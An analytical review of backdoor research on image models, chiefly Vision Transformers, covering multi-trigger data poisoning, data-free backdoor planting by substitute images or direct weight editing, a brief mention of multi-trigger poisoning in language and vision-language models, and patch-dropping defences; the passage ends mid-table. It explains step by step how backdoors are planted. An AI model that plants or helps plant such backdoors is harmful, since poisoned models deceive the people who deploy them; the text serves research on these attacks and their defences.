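Li and colleagues put ten well-known triggers into one training set to test whether they would work side by side. Their attack, MTBA, is the only multi-trigger attack that *Safety at Scale* lists. A public dataset could contain several triggers if multiple attackers poisoned it independently, or if one attacker wanted spares. In PASTA, Liu and colleagues instead train a single pattern to work in many patches.

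### How the triggers share a dataset

Three of the ten triggers are small and local: OnePixel (one altered pixel), BadNets (a checkerboard) and Trojan (an optimised patch). Adv is the BadNets checkerboard with adversarial noise. Blend, SIG (a wave pattern), Smooth and Nash (a photo filter) change the whole picture. WaNet warps the picture, and Dynamic generates a new pattern for each one.

Li and colleagues combine these triggers in three ways. Parallel poisoning simulates attackers who act at the same time. The researchers pick the images to poison at random, divide them equally among the triggers and put only one trigger in each image. With $T_k$ for the $k$-th of $m$ triggers, $D_k$ for its share of the images and $y'_k$ for the false label, training minimises one clean loss and $m$ backdoor losses:

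$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_k(x)),\,y'_k\big)$$

In sequential poisoning, the attackers act one after another, and the model trains further after each new trigger. In hybrid poisoning, a single attacker puts several triggers in the same image.

There are also three labelling schemes. A shared target gives every poisoned image the same false label. Next-class labelling moves each image to the following class, $y'=(y+1) \bmod K$ for $K$ classes, so a CIFAR-10 cat is labelled a deer. For random-class labelling, the published formula seems to draw a new label for every image. No model could learn to predict such labels, so the high success rates make sense only if each trigger has its own randomly drawn class.

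Many detectors look for one class that stands out as the target, and they did much worse when the attack had many targets.

### Ten triggers in one model

For the parallel attack on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained two CNNs (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones) and two ViTs (ViT-Small and ViT-Base). The table gives the ASR averaged over all ten triggers and all four models. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each trigger is applied to 500 images at a total poisoning rate of 10% and to only ten at 0.2%.

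| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | Shared target (%) | Next class (%) | Random class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50 | 88.04 | 86.40 |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93 | 38.43 | 65.67 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99 | 15.39 | 41.16 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25 | 2.97 | 23.28 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the triggers work about as well together as alone. On ResNet-18 with a shared target, their average ASR was 97.95% when combined and 97.96% when each was used in a separate model. Clean accuracy was 92.88% for the combined model and averaged 93.11% for the single-trigger models. Both experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, so each trigger apparently had 5,000 images when used alone and 500 when combined. However, competition between triggers would be hard to detect with success rates this close to 100%.

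The drop at lower rates is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to differences in the triggers' strength and explicitly say that it is not caused by one trigger overwriting another, although their introduction says that overwriting happens at rates as low as 0.2%. Planting each trigger alone with ten images would help settle the question, but they report no such test. The triggers certainly vary in strength, since with a shared target and ten images each, Dynamic still worked 90.28% of the time and Smooth 1.81%.

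Next-class labelling probably fails at low poisoning rates because the model must learn ten rules for each trigger, one per original class. Ten poisoned images spread over ten classes provide about one example of each rule. The model must also recognise the image's original class to predict the next one, so an ordinary classification error usually makes the attack fail.

### Similar triggers get confused

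Under random-class labelling, most triggers did nearly as well at the 10% rate as with a shared target. The large exceptions were BadNets, whose ASR fell from 100% to 51.61%, and Adv, whose ASR fell from 99.75% to 41.76%. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns like these.

More specifically, the model may have been unable to distinguish the two triggers, since both use the same checkerboard. With different target classes, it would then predict one of the two targets regardless of which trigger was present, and the triggers' success rates would add up to about 100%. The measured rates add up to between 90% and 96% on each of the four models. With a shared target, confusing the triggers would not lower the success rates, which fits the near-perfect results there.

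The results for ten images per trigger follow the same pattern. Changing from a shared target to random classes lowered the ASR of Trojan from 33.89% to 12.36%, of Adv from 38.40% to 13.48% and of Dynamic from 90.28% to 53.89%. Blend and SIG look quite different from the other triggers, and their ASRs changed by less than five percentage points. When similar triggers share a target, the model can perhaps learn each one partly from the others' examples.

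These comparisons use few test images. The random-class percentages on individual models match fractions with denominators of about 90 (BadNets on ViT-Base, at 54.84%, is 51 out of 93), so one image changes a score by about a percentage point. The halving of BadNets' score is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between models may be.

### Whether the attack is specific to Vision Transformers

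*Safety at Scale* suggests that multi-trigger attacks exploit the way ViTs process data. If that were so, MTBA should work noticeably better on ViTs than on CNNs. The next table averages results over the ten triggers for each model at the 10% rate. The clean accuracy is for next-class labelling.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Shared target (%) | Next class (%) | Random class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
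| ResNet-18 | 90.7 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 85.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.0 | 98.5 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| ViT-Small | 98.3 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT-Base | 98.5 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 86.5 |

With a shared target or random classes, the ASRs of all four models are within a point of one another. The ViTs have clearly higher ASRs only under next-class labelling, where accuracy on the ordinary task helps the attack. There, ViT-Base's ASR is 15 points above ResNet-18's, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher, which could account for about half of the gap.

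The ViTs also had the advantage of pre-training. Li and colleagues trained the CNNs from scratch on 32×32-pixel images for 60 epochs, but fine-tuned pre-trained ViTs on the same images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. They suggest that attention among tokens may slightly weaken some triggers in ViTs. The OnePixel result with a shared target fits this explanation on ViT-Base (91.76%, against 94.53% on ResNet-18), but most of the other results do not.

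The gap is wider on ImageNet-20, a 20-class subset of ImageNet with 26,000 training images. The table shows clean accuracy and the ASR of five triggers at the 10% rate, in per cent.

| Labels | Model | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | SIG | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared target | ResNet-50 | 76.90 | 90.20 | 18.60 | 92.40 | 73.10 | 92.10 |
| Shared target | ViT-Base | 93.10 | 97.90 | 43.90 | 99.70 | 96.90 | 95.80 |
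| Next class | ResNet-50 | 75.50 | 47.80 | 16.10 | 52.20 | 39.80 | 54.10 |
| Next class | ViT-Base | 93.70 | 91.60 | 38.50 | 89.70 | 86.10 | 86.90 |
| Random class | ResNet-50 | 76.60 | 83.90 | 20.10 | 95.50 | 69.30 | 92.00 |
| Random class | ViT-Base | 93.60 | 99.00 | 46.60 | 99.80 | 96.10 | 97.70 |

ViT-Base has the higher ASR in every comparison. But ResNet-50 had to learn the task from 26,000 images and is a weaker classifier, with clean accuracy 16 to 18 points lower. A fair test would start both models from similar pre-training.

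The table also shows that the triggers don't always coexist well. Trojan, which worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 with a shared target, never reached 50% here. At a total rate of 1%, the whole-image triggers generally did better than BadNets and Trojan, and Li and colleagues suspect that higher resolution makes whole-image patterns easier to learn. But the results at this rate are erratic. On ViT-Base, BadNets worked 9.30% of the time with a shared target and 70.30% with random classes, though the shared target should have done better if sharing made the attack easier.

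This evidence suggests that multi-trigger attacks are not specific to ViTs. Yuan and colleagues' version of BadViT with three patch-wise triggers better fits the description of a multi-trigger attack designed for ViTs.

### Overwriting and cross-activation

In the sequential experiment, Li and colleagues added a new trigger every ten epochs and tested the model against all the triggers each time. OnePixel's attack success rate was 91.85% at first, but fell to 40.95% after they added BadNets and to 2.48% after they added Trojan. They call this overwriting and report the same trend for almost every trigger.

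All these results come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers had in mind users who download and fine-tune a large model that someone has already poisoned. Many ViT users do fine-tune downloaded models, but the experiment does not show how quickly a pre-trained ViT would forget an earlier trigger.

It is also unclear which images the later attackers poisoned. Li and colleagues say in their threat model that sequential attackers poison the same images and stack their triggers, but in describing the method they say that each attacker uses separate, clean images. If the attackers reuse the same images, a later trigger can overwrite an earlier one in the data itself, by covering or relabeling it. If they use separate images, overwriting has to happen in the model's weights.

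The equations follow the second version, which keeps all the earlier poisoned images in the training set. The final set would then match the one for parallel poisoning, in which OnePixel worked 94.53% of the time on the same network. A fall to 2.48% is hard to explain if the OnePixel images were still there. More likely, they were missing from the later rounds or other triggers had replaced them, and the model lost the OnePixel backdoor because it was no longer trained on it. Training for ten more epochs on clean images alone would show how much of the drop comes from the new trigger and how much from further training.

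Some triggers also activated other triggers' backdoors, which Li and colleagues call cross-activation. The Trojan trigger activated the Dynamic backdoor 93.66% of the time, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time. Both triggers are optimised patterns, and the researchers think that similar pixels explain the effect. This would mean that defenders can face more working triggers than attackers planted.

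However, the researchers use the term for two different effects. In the first, a pattern similar to the trigger sets off an existing backdoor at test time. In the second, training on a new trigger revives an old one, as when the ASR of BadNets rose from 45% back to 100% after they added Dynamic. They also give 45% and 100% as the rates at which Smooth and Dynamic activate the BadNets backdoor, so it is unclear which effect these figures measure. They do not state the labelling scheme for this experiment either. If the triggers share a target label, a model that confuses two of them will appear to cross-activate them.

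They propose three possible mechanisms, none of which they have tested yet: strong triggers may dominate training, similar triggers may use the same neurons, and traces of an old trigger may survive in the weights.

### Several triggers in one picture

The hybrid attack applies BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet to the same CIFAR-10 picture. Each step blends the next trigger, $t_k$, into the result of the previous step:

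$$x_k=\lambda t_k+(1-\lambda)x_{k-1},\qquad \lambda=0.25$$

After four steps, the last trigger has a weight of 25% and the first has only about 11% (0.25 × 0.75³). This may be why triggers applied early tended to lose effectiveness when Li and colleagues changed the order.

The full combination reached an ASR of at least 90%. Some of its triggers also worked alone, although the model was trained on them only in combination. Within the first 20 epochs, Nash alone reached 96.70% and WaNet 45.81%, but by the end of training they had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%. Partway through training, the model also responded to Blend and SIG, which were not in the combination, but it later stopped doing so. The evidence on Dynamic is contradictory, since the researchers say both that it works poorly in a hybrid and that it kept a high ASR in every order they tried.

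An attacker may not want the parts to work alone, because a defender could then find the backdoor through any one of them. *A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) prevents this on a CNN by also training it on pictures that contain only one part and keep their correct labels.

### Earlier studies on convolutional networks

*Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) had already examined how triggers interact, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although Li and colleagues write that no earlier study had done so. Its results were nearly the opposite of theirs. A single attacker had an ASR of 92.5%. The average fell to 45.4% with two attackers, 22.3% with five and 12.7% with ten.

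The amount of poisoning does not explain the disagreement, since Datta's attackers poisoned 12% of the total data (a fifth of the 60% they supplied), close to the 10% in MTBA. The triggers are a more likely cause, because each attacker used a random scatter of coloured pixels instead of a distinct, established pattern. But confusion between similar triggers can't be the whole explanation, because the attackers in one experiment all had the same target and still harmed one another.

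The results also vary within the study. When four attackers all targeted "bird" and poisoned at the same rate, success rates were 12% to 14% in one experiment and 45% to 53% in another. In the second experiment, giving each attacker a different target lowered the rates to between 15% and 25%. This drop agrees with MTBA, where separate targets also made coexistence harder.

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, support the view that many triggers can coexist. Their attacker takes ordinary images from each target class, converts them to greyscale and uses a neural network to hide them invisibly in other pictures. With ten such triggers for each of five target classes, or 50 in all, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.88% on one CNN and 99.81% on another. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. (Li and colleagues list this study as using at most two triggers and one dataset,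 which is wrong on both counts.)

A single attacker designed all 50 triggers, and this coordination may be part of why they worked. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) coordinates its triggers so that what the model learns about one class's trigger carries over to the others. The attack can therefore target all 1,000 ImageNet classes after poisoning 0.15% of the training data, about 1,900 images or fewer than two per class. By contrast, *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) finds that independent attackers conflict with one another in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

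Multiple triggers can also coexist in language models. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), three trigger phrases in one model each worked about as well as they did alone, with differences of at most two percentage points.

### Keeping triggers apart

The closest later work on ViTs concerns models that describe images in words, which usually process the image with a pre-trained ViT. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) planted up to four triggers in such models, each meant to produce text about a different concept. The attacker has access to the image encoder and can add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, but does not control training.

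The target confusion rate is the share of triggered images for which the model outputs a target that belongs to another trigger. Such mix-ups were common for older attacks adapted to this task. On MiniGPT-v2, SIG's attack success rate fell from 78.80% with one target to 21.03% with four, where its confusion rate was 54.80%. The success rate of the blended-image attack fell from 98.00% to 71.95%. On LLaVA-1.5, the blended attack with four triggers still had a success rate of 92.35%.

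In MTBA, SIG reached 99.45% under random-class labelling alongside nine other kinds of trigger. Here, variants of SIG probably interfered with one another, which would again suggest that similarity between triggers matters more than their number.

*MTAttack* therefore optimises all the triggers together so that the image encoder represents them differently. Let $s(i,k)$ be the similarity between a picture with trigger $i$ and a learned reference point for group $k$, where group 0 contains clean pictures and each other group belongs to one trigger. For $N$ triggers, the main loss can be written as

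$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,s(i,k)-s(i,i)}\Big)$$

The inner sum covers every group except $i$, including the clean group. The loss is small when each triggered image is close to its own reference point and far from the others. A second loss pulls images with the same trigger closer together. With four targets on MiniGPT-v2, the ASR was 99.03% and the confusion rate was 0.20%. The triggers also worked on images from a dataset the attacker had not used to design them.

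## Data-free attacks by substitute images and by weight editing

"Data-free" can refer to two kinds of attack. In DBIA, by Lv and colleagues, the attacker trains a backdoor into a ViT with images from unrelated datasets. In DF-LoGiT, by Shen and colleagues, the attacker calculates new weights from the old ones, without images or training. *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) traces the looser meaning, which covers attacks like DBIA, to research on transferring knowledge between models. In that research, "data-free" means having no access to the training or test data.

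Both attacks alter the weights of a trained model. Training on unrelated substitute images may reduce the model's accuracy on its real task, and the attacker has no data from that task to check whether it has. Editing the weights directly avoids this training, but the attacker has to understand the model well enough to predict the effect of each change.

### DBIA: a backdoor trained on unrelated images

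DBIA's attacker cannot compute the clean loss in the standard backdoor objective because an image from an unrelated dataset often has no correct label among the victim's classes. The attacker therefore trains only on triggered images, all with the target label. Without a constraint on training, the model might soon assign that label to every image.

Lv and colleagues try to prevent this with a trigger that captures attention. They reason that if the model attends almost entirely to the trigger, the rest of the picture hardly matters and can come from anywhere. Let $A(x)$ be the model's attention map for picture $x$, usually taken from the last layer, and let $m$ be an ideal map that equals 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. With $D_s$ for the substitute images, the trigger $t$ solves

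$$\min_t \sum_{x\in D_s}\big\|A(T(x))-m\big\|^2$$

This objective does not involve the target class. The attacker connects the trigger to that class in a second step, by fine-tuning a small group of last-layer neurons until the model classifies triggered substitute images as the target. Limiting how far each weight can move helps protect clean accuracy, though the limit is loose, since a weight may change by up to twice its own size.

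Lv and colleagues tested a ViT, a DeiT and a Swin on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as substitute data for ImageNet, and 2,000 CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10, which shares no classes with CIFAR-100. The trigger was a 48×48-pixel square covering 4.59% of the image. The ASR in the table is for triggered images from the real task.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | ASR (%) | Weights tuned (%) | Injection time (s) |
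|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT | 80.90 | 78.75 | 79.25 | 2.68 | 449 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 82.72 | 81.57 | 97.38 | 2.01 | 16 |
| ImageNet | Swin | 82.36 | 81.10 | 98.20 | 0.03 or 0.30 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.35 | 96.64 | 99.94 | 2.68 | 157 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 97.82 | 96.12 | 99.90 | 2.01 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin | 98.40 | 95.52 | 73.37 | 5.90 | 195 |

(The paper's table and text disagree on the share of weights tuned for Swin on ImageNet.)

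The attack is fast and usually effective, but an attacker without data from the task can measure its success only on substitute images, and so cannot tell when it has partly failed on real ones. On triggered substitute images, the ASR was above 99% for all six models, because Lv and colleagues trained until it passed that level. On real images, it was only 79.25% for the ImageNet ViT and 73.37% for the CIFAR-10 Swin.

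The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also noticeable. The ViT's error rate rose by 2.71 points, from 0.65% to 3.36%, so it made about five times as many mistakes.

The contribution of the attention-capturing trigger is less clear. Lv and colleagues attribute the 16-second result for DeiT to how much attention the trigger received, about 15 times as much as the background. But Swin's backdoor on ImageNet took less time to plant and worked better than the ViT's, even though Swin's ratio was only 1.38 and the ViT's was 7.20. They measured attention differently in Swin, so the ratios may not be comparable. A test with a plain square in place of the optimised trigger would have been more informative, but they do not report one.

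DBIA did poorly on CNNs. On ResNet-50 it reached an ASR of 33.65% and lowered accuracy by 12 points, and on VGG19 it reached 33.20% and lowered accuracy by 18 points. Lv and colleagues think the main reason is that it is harder to identify which parts of an image a CNN relies on.

### Objections from the designers of TrojViT

Zheng and colleagues criticise DBIA for generating its substitute data slowly and for using one square trigger regardless of the importance of individual patches. They also object that DBIA optimises the trigger for attention alone, not for the target class, and changes too many weights. In their comparison on DeiT-Small, DBIA changed 0.44 million weights and TrojViT changed 213. DBIA also had lower clean accuracy (78.32% against 79.19%) and a lower ASR (97.38% against 99.96%).

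The number of weights matters much less to DBIA's attacker, who replaces the whole model file, than to an attacker who must flip bits in memory. The complaint about slow data generation also seems inconsistent with Lv and colleagues' description, in which the attacker collects existing images. They estimate that the complete attack on DeiT takes 166 seconds, compared with 83,247 seconds for the older Trojaning Attack, which has to reconstruct an image for each of the 1,000 classes.

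The objection about the target class is more persuasive. In TrojViT's tests, targeting both attention and the target class gave better results than pursuing the target class alone, though Zheng and colleagues did not report a version trained for attention alone. TrojViT's attacker also has images from the real task, an advantage that DBIA's attacker lacks.

The figures for DBIA may not come from a new experiment. The ASR of 97.38% and the accuracy loss of 1.15 points both match what Lv and colleagues reported for DeiT on ImageNet. The 0.44 million weights are about 2% of DeiT-Small's 22 million, which is also the share they reported. But the clean models scored 82.72% in one paper and 79.47% in the other, so they were apparently different versions of DeiT.

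### Using the original model to preserve accuracy

Two years later, largely the same team found a better substitute for the missing clean loss. Lv, Yue and colleagues train the backdoored model to give the same outputs as the original model on substitute images without a trigger. This requires no correct labels. If $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the backdoored one, the objective is

$$\min_{f'}\ \sum_{x\in D_s}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_{\text{bd}}}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(T(x)),y^*\big)$$

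During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises when the backdoor is lagging and falls when the model's outputs have drifted too far from the original ones. The attacker can measure both on substitute images.

A test with photographs of celebrities' faces shows how much the first term matters. When Lv, Yue and colleagues poisoned an ImageNet ViT with these faces in the ordinary way, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The ASR was 99.95%, but a model that always gave the target class would score about as well. With the new objective, the same faces gave an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 79.74%, less than a percentage point below the original 80.56%. Replacing the faces with ImageNet pictures raised clean accuracy only to 80.54%.

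In a direct comparison on the ImageNet ViT, the new attack reached an ASR of 100% and lost 0.43 points of accuracy, while DBIA reached 79.25% and lost 1.90 points. The new attack also reached 99.31% on VGG16, a CNN, and lost only 0.36 points. DBIA therefore probably did poorly on CNNs because of its method, not because CNNs are generally resistant to training on unrelated images.

The difference in speed is harder to judge. Lv, Yue and colleagues report 3.58 minutes for the new attack and 30.13 minutes for DBIA, but DBIA's own paper gives an injection time of 449 seconds (about 7.5 minutes) on a ViT. In the main experiment of the 2023 paper, the new attack took 72 minutes after near-duplicate removal cut the 162,770 substitute face images by 98%. With the full set it took about 72 hours, and accuracy and ASR were almost the same.

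### Weight editing in convolutional networks

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor in a CNN without using any images. The method, DFBA, sets aside one neuron in every layer before the output to form a path through the network. The neuron in the first layer acts as a switch that responds only to the pixels where the trigger will be. The path's later neurons amplify its signal, which raises the target class's score at the output and lowers all the others.

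The path has almost no effect on ordinary pictures because its neurons use ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. Cao and colleagues prove that the switch stays at zero unless the pixels in the trigger's position are very close to the trigger. For every picture that leaves the switch off, the backdoored network gives the same output as the original network with the path's neurons removed, so fine-tuning on such pictures will not change the path.

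The theorem does not determine how much accuracy the network loses without those neurons, but Cao and colleagues measured the loss. It was below one point on four small datasets and about 2.6 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. The ASR was 100% in all ten tests, and editing ResNet-101 took 0.07 seconds. They left extending the attack to Transformers for future work.

### Why the CNN method fails on a ViT

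When Shen and colleagues adapted DFBA to DeiT-Small, the model's clean accuracy fell to 2.12% and the attack success rate was zero.

In a CNN, each neuron on the path takes input directly from the previous one, so the switch's signal has a fixed route to the output. In a ViT, the switch responds in the token of the patch that contains the trigger, and its signal can reach [CLS] only through self-attention, which mixes that token with all the others. Little of the signal reaches [CLS] unless something makes the trigger stand out. Shen and colleagues examined the [CLS] token in each layer and found that the DFBA signal distinguished triggered from clean images little better than chance.

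Accuracy probably drops for a related reason. In the CNN, the path's neurons carry only the trigger signal, but the coordinate that the adapted attack uses in the ViT also carries ordinary information about the image. Amplifying it in every layer therefore distorts the model's normal processing.

Shen and colleagues tried several coordinates and strengths of amplification, with similar results. But they tested only one way of adapting DFBA, which they devised while presenting an alternative. DF-LoGiT keeps DFBA's idea of a reserved path from trigger to output, but changes how the signal enters the path and how the model protects it.

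### DF-LoGiT in four stages

DF-LoGiT first makes sure that the trigger draws attention. The attacker chooses an attention head in the first layer and uses the model's weights to compute a patch that the head responds to strongly. The attacker then edits the head so that the [CLS] token attends more to this patch. This can be planned without any images because the [CLS] token has not yet taken in image information when it enters the first layer, so its value there is always the same.

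The attacker next stores the signal in the [CLS] token. Attention alone is not enough, so the attacker also changes the head to produce a large value for the trigger, then writes that value to a reserved coordinate, one of the 768 numbers that make up the [CLS] token in ViT-Base.

The signal must then reach the last layer intact. Each layer of a ViT adds its output to the token's previous value through a shortcut called the residual path. The attacker weakens the connections that add to the reserved coordinate, so the signal passes through the intermediate layers almost unchanged while the rest of the [CLS] token continues to collect information about the image.

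A neuron in the last layer takes the reserved coordinate as input. When the signal is strong, the neuron shifts the [CLS] token in the direction that raises the target class's score. When the signal is weak, the neuron should have little effect, and the model classifies the picture as usual.

The attack changes existing weights and adds no components, so the edited model has the same architecture as the original.

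### Requiring several triggers at once

DF-LoGiT can also require at least $m$ of $n$ triggers to be present. Each trigger has its own patch position and attention head and sends its signal to a separate coordinate of the first attention layer's output. A neuron in the first layer adds these signals and sends a signal along the rest of the path only if the total is high enough.

Suppose an attacker prepares three patches, for the left, right and top of the picture, and wants any two to activate the backdoor. For simplicity, let each patch add 1 to the total when present and 0 when absent, and let the backdoor activate when the total exceeds 1.5. The left patch alone gives 1, so the backdoor stays inactive. The left and top patches together give 2, which activates it. All three give 3, so the attack still works if something hides one of them.

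As in *A4O*, the multi-trigger attack on a CNN, someone who finds one patch and tests it alone will see normal behaviour. The spare patch also makes the attack more reliable.

### What the theorems prove and assume

Shen and colleagues prove that the trigger produces a distinct signal in the first layer and that this signal can reach the last layer unchanged.

The result about the first layer is a lemma with three assumptions:

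- The queries and keys in the chosen head have limited length.
- Ordinary patches rarely give a large value in the coordinate used to detect the trigger. With high probability, none in a picture exceeds some level $\tau$.
- The trigger gives a value of at least $\kappa$, which is greater than $\tau$.

The proof first shows that strengthening the match between the [CLS] token and the trigger raises the trigger's attention score above every other score by at least some gap $\Gamma$. In a picture with $N$ patches, the trigger's share $a$ of the attention is then at least

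$$a \ge \frac{1}{1+Ne^{-\Gamma}}$$

This share approaches 1 as the gap grows.

The proof then compares the worst cases. With the trigger, the signal is at least $a\kappa-(1-a)\tau$, because the other tokens could pull it down. Without the trigger, it is at most $\tau$. Apart from a positive scaling factor, the difference is therefore at least

$$a\kappa-(2-a)\tau$$

The guarantee requires $\kappa$ to be only slightly larger than $\tau$ when $a$ is close to 1, but more than three times as large when the trigger gets only half of the attention. The lemma therefore depends on strong enough amplification as well as its three listed assumptions. The proof also requires the relevant part of the [CLS] token's query to have the right sign, which an attacker can check in the weights.

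Shen and colleagues design the trigger to produce a large value, but their proof relies heavily on the assumption that this value exceeds those of ordinary patches. Their measurements support the conclusion more directly. For 99.9% of the ImageNet validation images, adding the trigger raised the stored signal by at least 3.31 on the model's internal scale.

The transport result follows directly from the residual path, which leaves the reserved coordinate's value unchanged if no intermediate layer adds to it. The actual attack reduces these additions to nearly zero instead of removing them, so that the edited weights still resemble the model's other weights. Measurements across the layers show that the signal still remains distinct.

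Neither result guarantees that the attack succeeds or that the model stays accurate. The final stage raises the target class's score, but other scores can also change, and neither proof shows that the target's score will always be the highest. The paper's conclusion lists a limit on the loss of clean accuracy among its theoretical guarantees, but the proofs do not provide one. The evidence that the loss is small comes from experiments.

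### Experimental results for DF-LoGiT

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on three ImageNet models, with "goldfish" as the target class. Each trigger filled one 16×16 patch, about half a percent of the picture. The table gives the accuracy on pictures without a trigger and the time taken to edit the weights.

| Model | Triggers required | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | ASR (%) | Editing time (ms) |
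|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 1 of 1 | 72.13 | 70.93 | 99.85 | 3.62 |
| DeiT-Small | 1 of 1 | 79.83 | 79.36 | 100.00 | 3.26 |
| ViT-Base | 1 of 1 | 80.99 | 79.67 | 100.00 | 2.70 |
| DeiT-Small | 2 of 3 | 79.83 | 78.88 | 98.72 | 43.55 |

The attack is far faster than DBIA and needs a much smaller trigger. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.47 to 1.32 points, a loss similar to or somewhat smaller than DBIA's on ImageNet, though the two teams used different versions of the models.

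The two-of-three rule worked as intended. The ASR ranged from 95.10% to 100% for the three possible pairs of triggers and was 100% for all three together. A single trigger produced the target class for at most 0.47% of pictures, but it reduced accuracy, in the worst case to 77.34%, perhaps because the patch covered part of the object. Shen and colleagues do not report the unmodified model's accuracy on pictures with the same patches, which would show how much of this drop comes from the covering alone.

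They also disabled one part of the mechanism at a time in the two-of-three version. In the next table, "ordinary pictures" are those with no trigger or only one.

| Part disabled | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Ordinary pictures classified as goldfish (%) | ASR, two triggers (%) | ASR, three triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.23 | 0.24 | 98.30 | 100.00 |
| Storing the signal in [CLS] | 73.09 | 7.24 | 4.17 | 0.03 |
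| Counting the triggers | 78.59 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Protecting the signal between layers | 53.28 | 32.01 | 67.95 | 95.61 |
| Shifting the target class's score | 78.41 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.00 |

Protecting the signal matters as much for clean accuracy as for the attack. Without this protection, ordinary information leaks into the reserved coordinate and often activates the last stage, so the model classifies nearly a third of clean images as goldfish.

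The last row shows that the patches alone do not cause the misclassification, whereas TrojViT's trigger partly worked on an unmodified model. When Shen and colleagues changed only the direction of the final shift, the model classified triggered pictures as a different chosen class, with an ASR of 98.65% for two triggers and 100% for three. This is good evidence that the attack does not depend on an especially easy target class, although two classes are a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000.

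### Calculated and trained backdoors

Experiments can measure how often a trained backdoor works without showing why. Lv and colleagues designed DBIA around attention, but their results do not show that attention explains its success. The reason is also unclear for Liu and colleagues' PASTA, whose trigger worked without attracting much of the model's attention. DF-LoGiT specifies each step of its mechanism, so it could predict where the signal should appear and confirm the prediction by switching parts off.

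DF-LoGiT's calculation shows that an attacker does not need any images, a question DBIA leaves open. Keeping both the training data and similar data secret therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in a ViT whose weights an attacker can change.

However, a designed mechanism may be very different from the one a ViT learns from poisoned images. Training might spread the backdoor over many neurons and coordinates, or use features the model already has. DF-LoGiT therefore shows one way a ViT can contain a backdoor, but gives little evidence about how the backdoors in BadViT or MTBA work.

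Training can also be easier to adapt to a new architecture. All four stages of DF-LoGiT rely on the [CLS] token, and Shen and colleagues tested only models that have one. Swin has no [CLS] token, so an attacker would have to redesign the calculation for it. To use DBIA on Swin, Lv and colleagues only had to measure attention differently and rerun the same optimisation.

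## Tests of defences and studies of model internals

Most of the success rates in the earlier sections come from models with no defence. Defences try to detect triggered images as they arrive, identify backdoored models before use, or remove backdoors from the weights. Many of these methods were developed for CNNs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites results from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks, defences and backdoored models, in which such methods work well on CNNs but much less well on ViTs. Two of the main defences designed for ViTs use the way these models split images into patches.

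### Dropping and shuffling patches

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan and colleagues divide an image into a grid of square patches, then either remove some of the patches at random (PatchDrop) or rearrange all of them in a random order (PatchShuffle).

PatchDrop works against small triggers. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ViTs backdoored with BadNets kept almost all their clean accuracy when nearly half of each image was removed, but their attack success rate fell when much less was removed. CNNs lost far more clean accuracy, and their backdoors were harder to disrupt.

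PatchShuffle is for triggers that cover the whole image. Doan and colleagues tested it with ReFool, which blends a faint reflection into the image. Shuffling the patches breaks up the objects, so a ViT's clean accuracy drops sharply, but the ASR drops only slightly because each patch still contains a piece of the reflection.

The defence counts how often the prediction changes over $T$ random trials. Let $D_t(x)$ be the picture after the $t$-th random drop, $S_t(x)$ the picture after the $t$-th random shuffle, and $\#$ the number of trials that meet a condition. The two counts are

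$$C_d=\#\{t\le T:\ f(D_t(x))\ne f(x)\},\qquad C_s=\#\{t\le T:\ f(S_t(x))\ne f(x)\}$$

The defence flags a picture if $C_d$ is unusually high or $C_s$ is unusually low. The defender sets these limits using fewer than 1,000 clean pictures, at the 90th percentile of $C_d$ (dropping) and the 10th percentile of $C_s$ (shuffling).

PatchDrop needs repeated trials because one trial often misses a small trigger. If the trigger fills one square and each trial removes 10% of the squares, a single trial removes the trigger 10% of the time. Over 20 trials, the chance of removing it at least once is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The label of an easily recognised clean picture may never change across the trials, so even one or two changes can be suspicious.

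The table compares the ViT with BiT, the large pre-trained CNN. "Caught" is the percentage of triggered pictures that the defence flagged, and "false alarms" is the percentage of clean pictures that it flagged.

| Trigger | Dataset | ViT, caught | ViT, false alarms | BiT, caught | BiT, false alarms |
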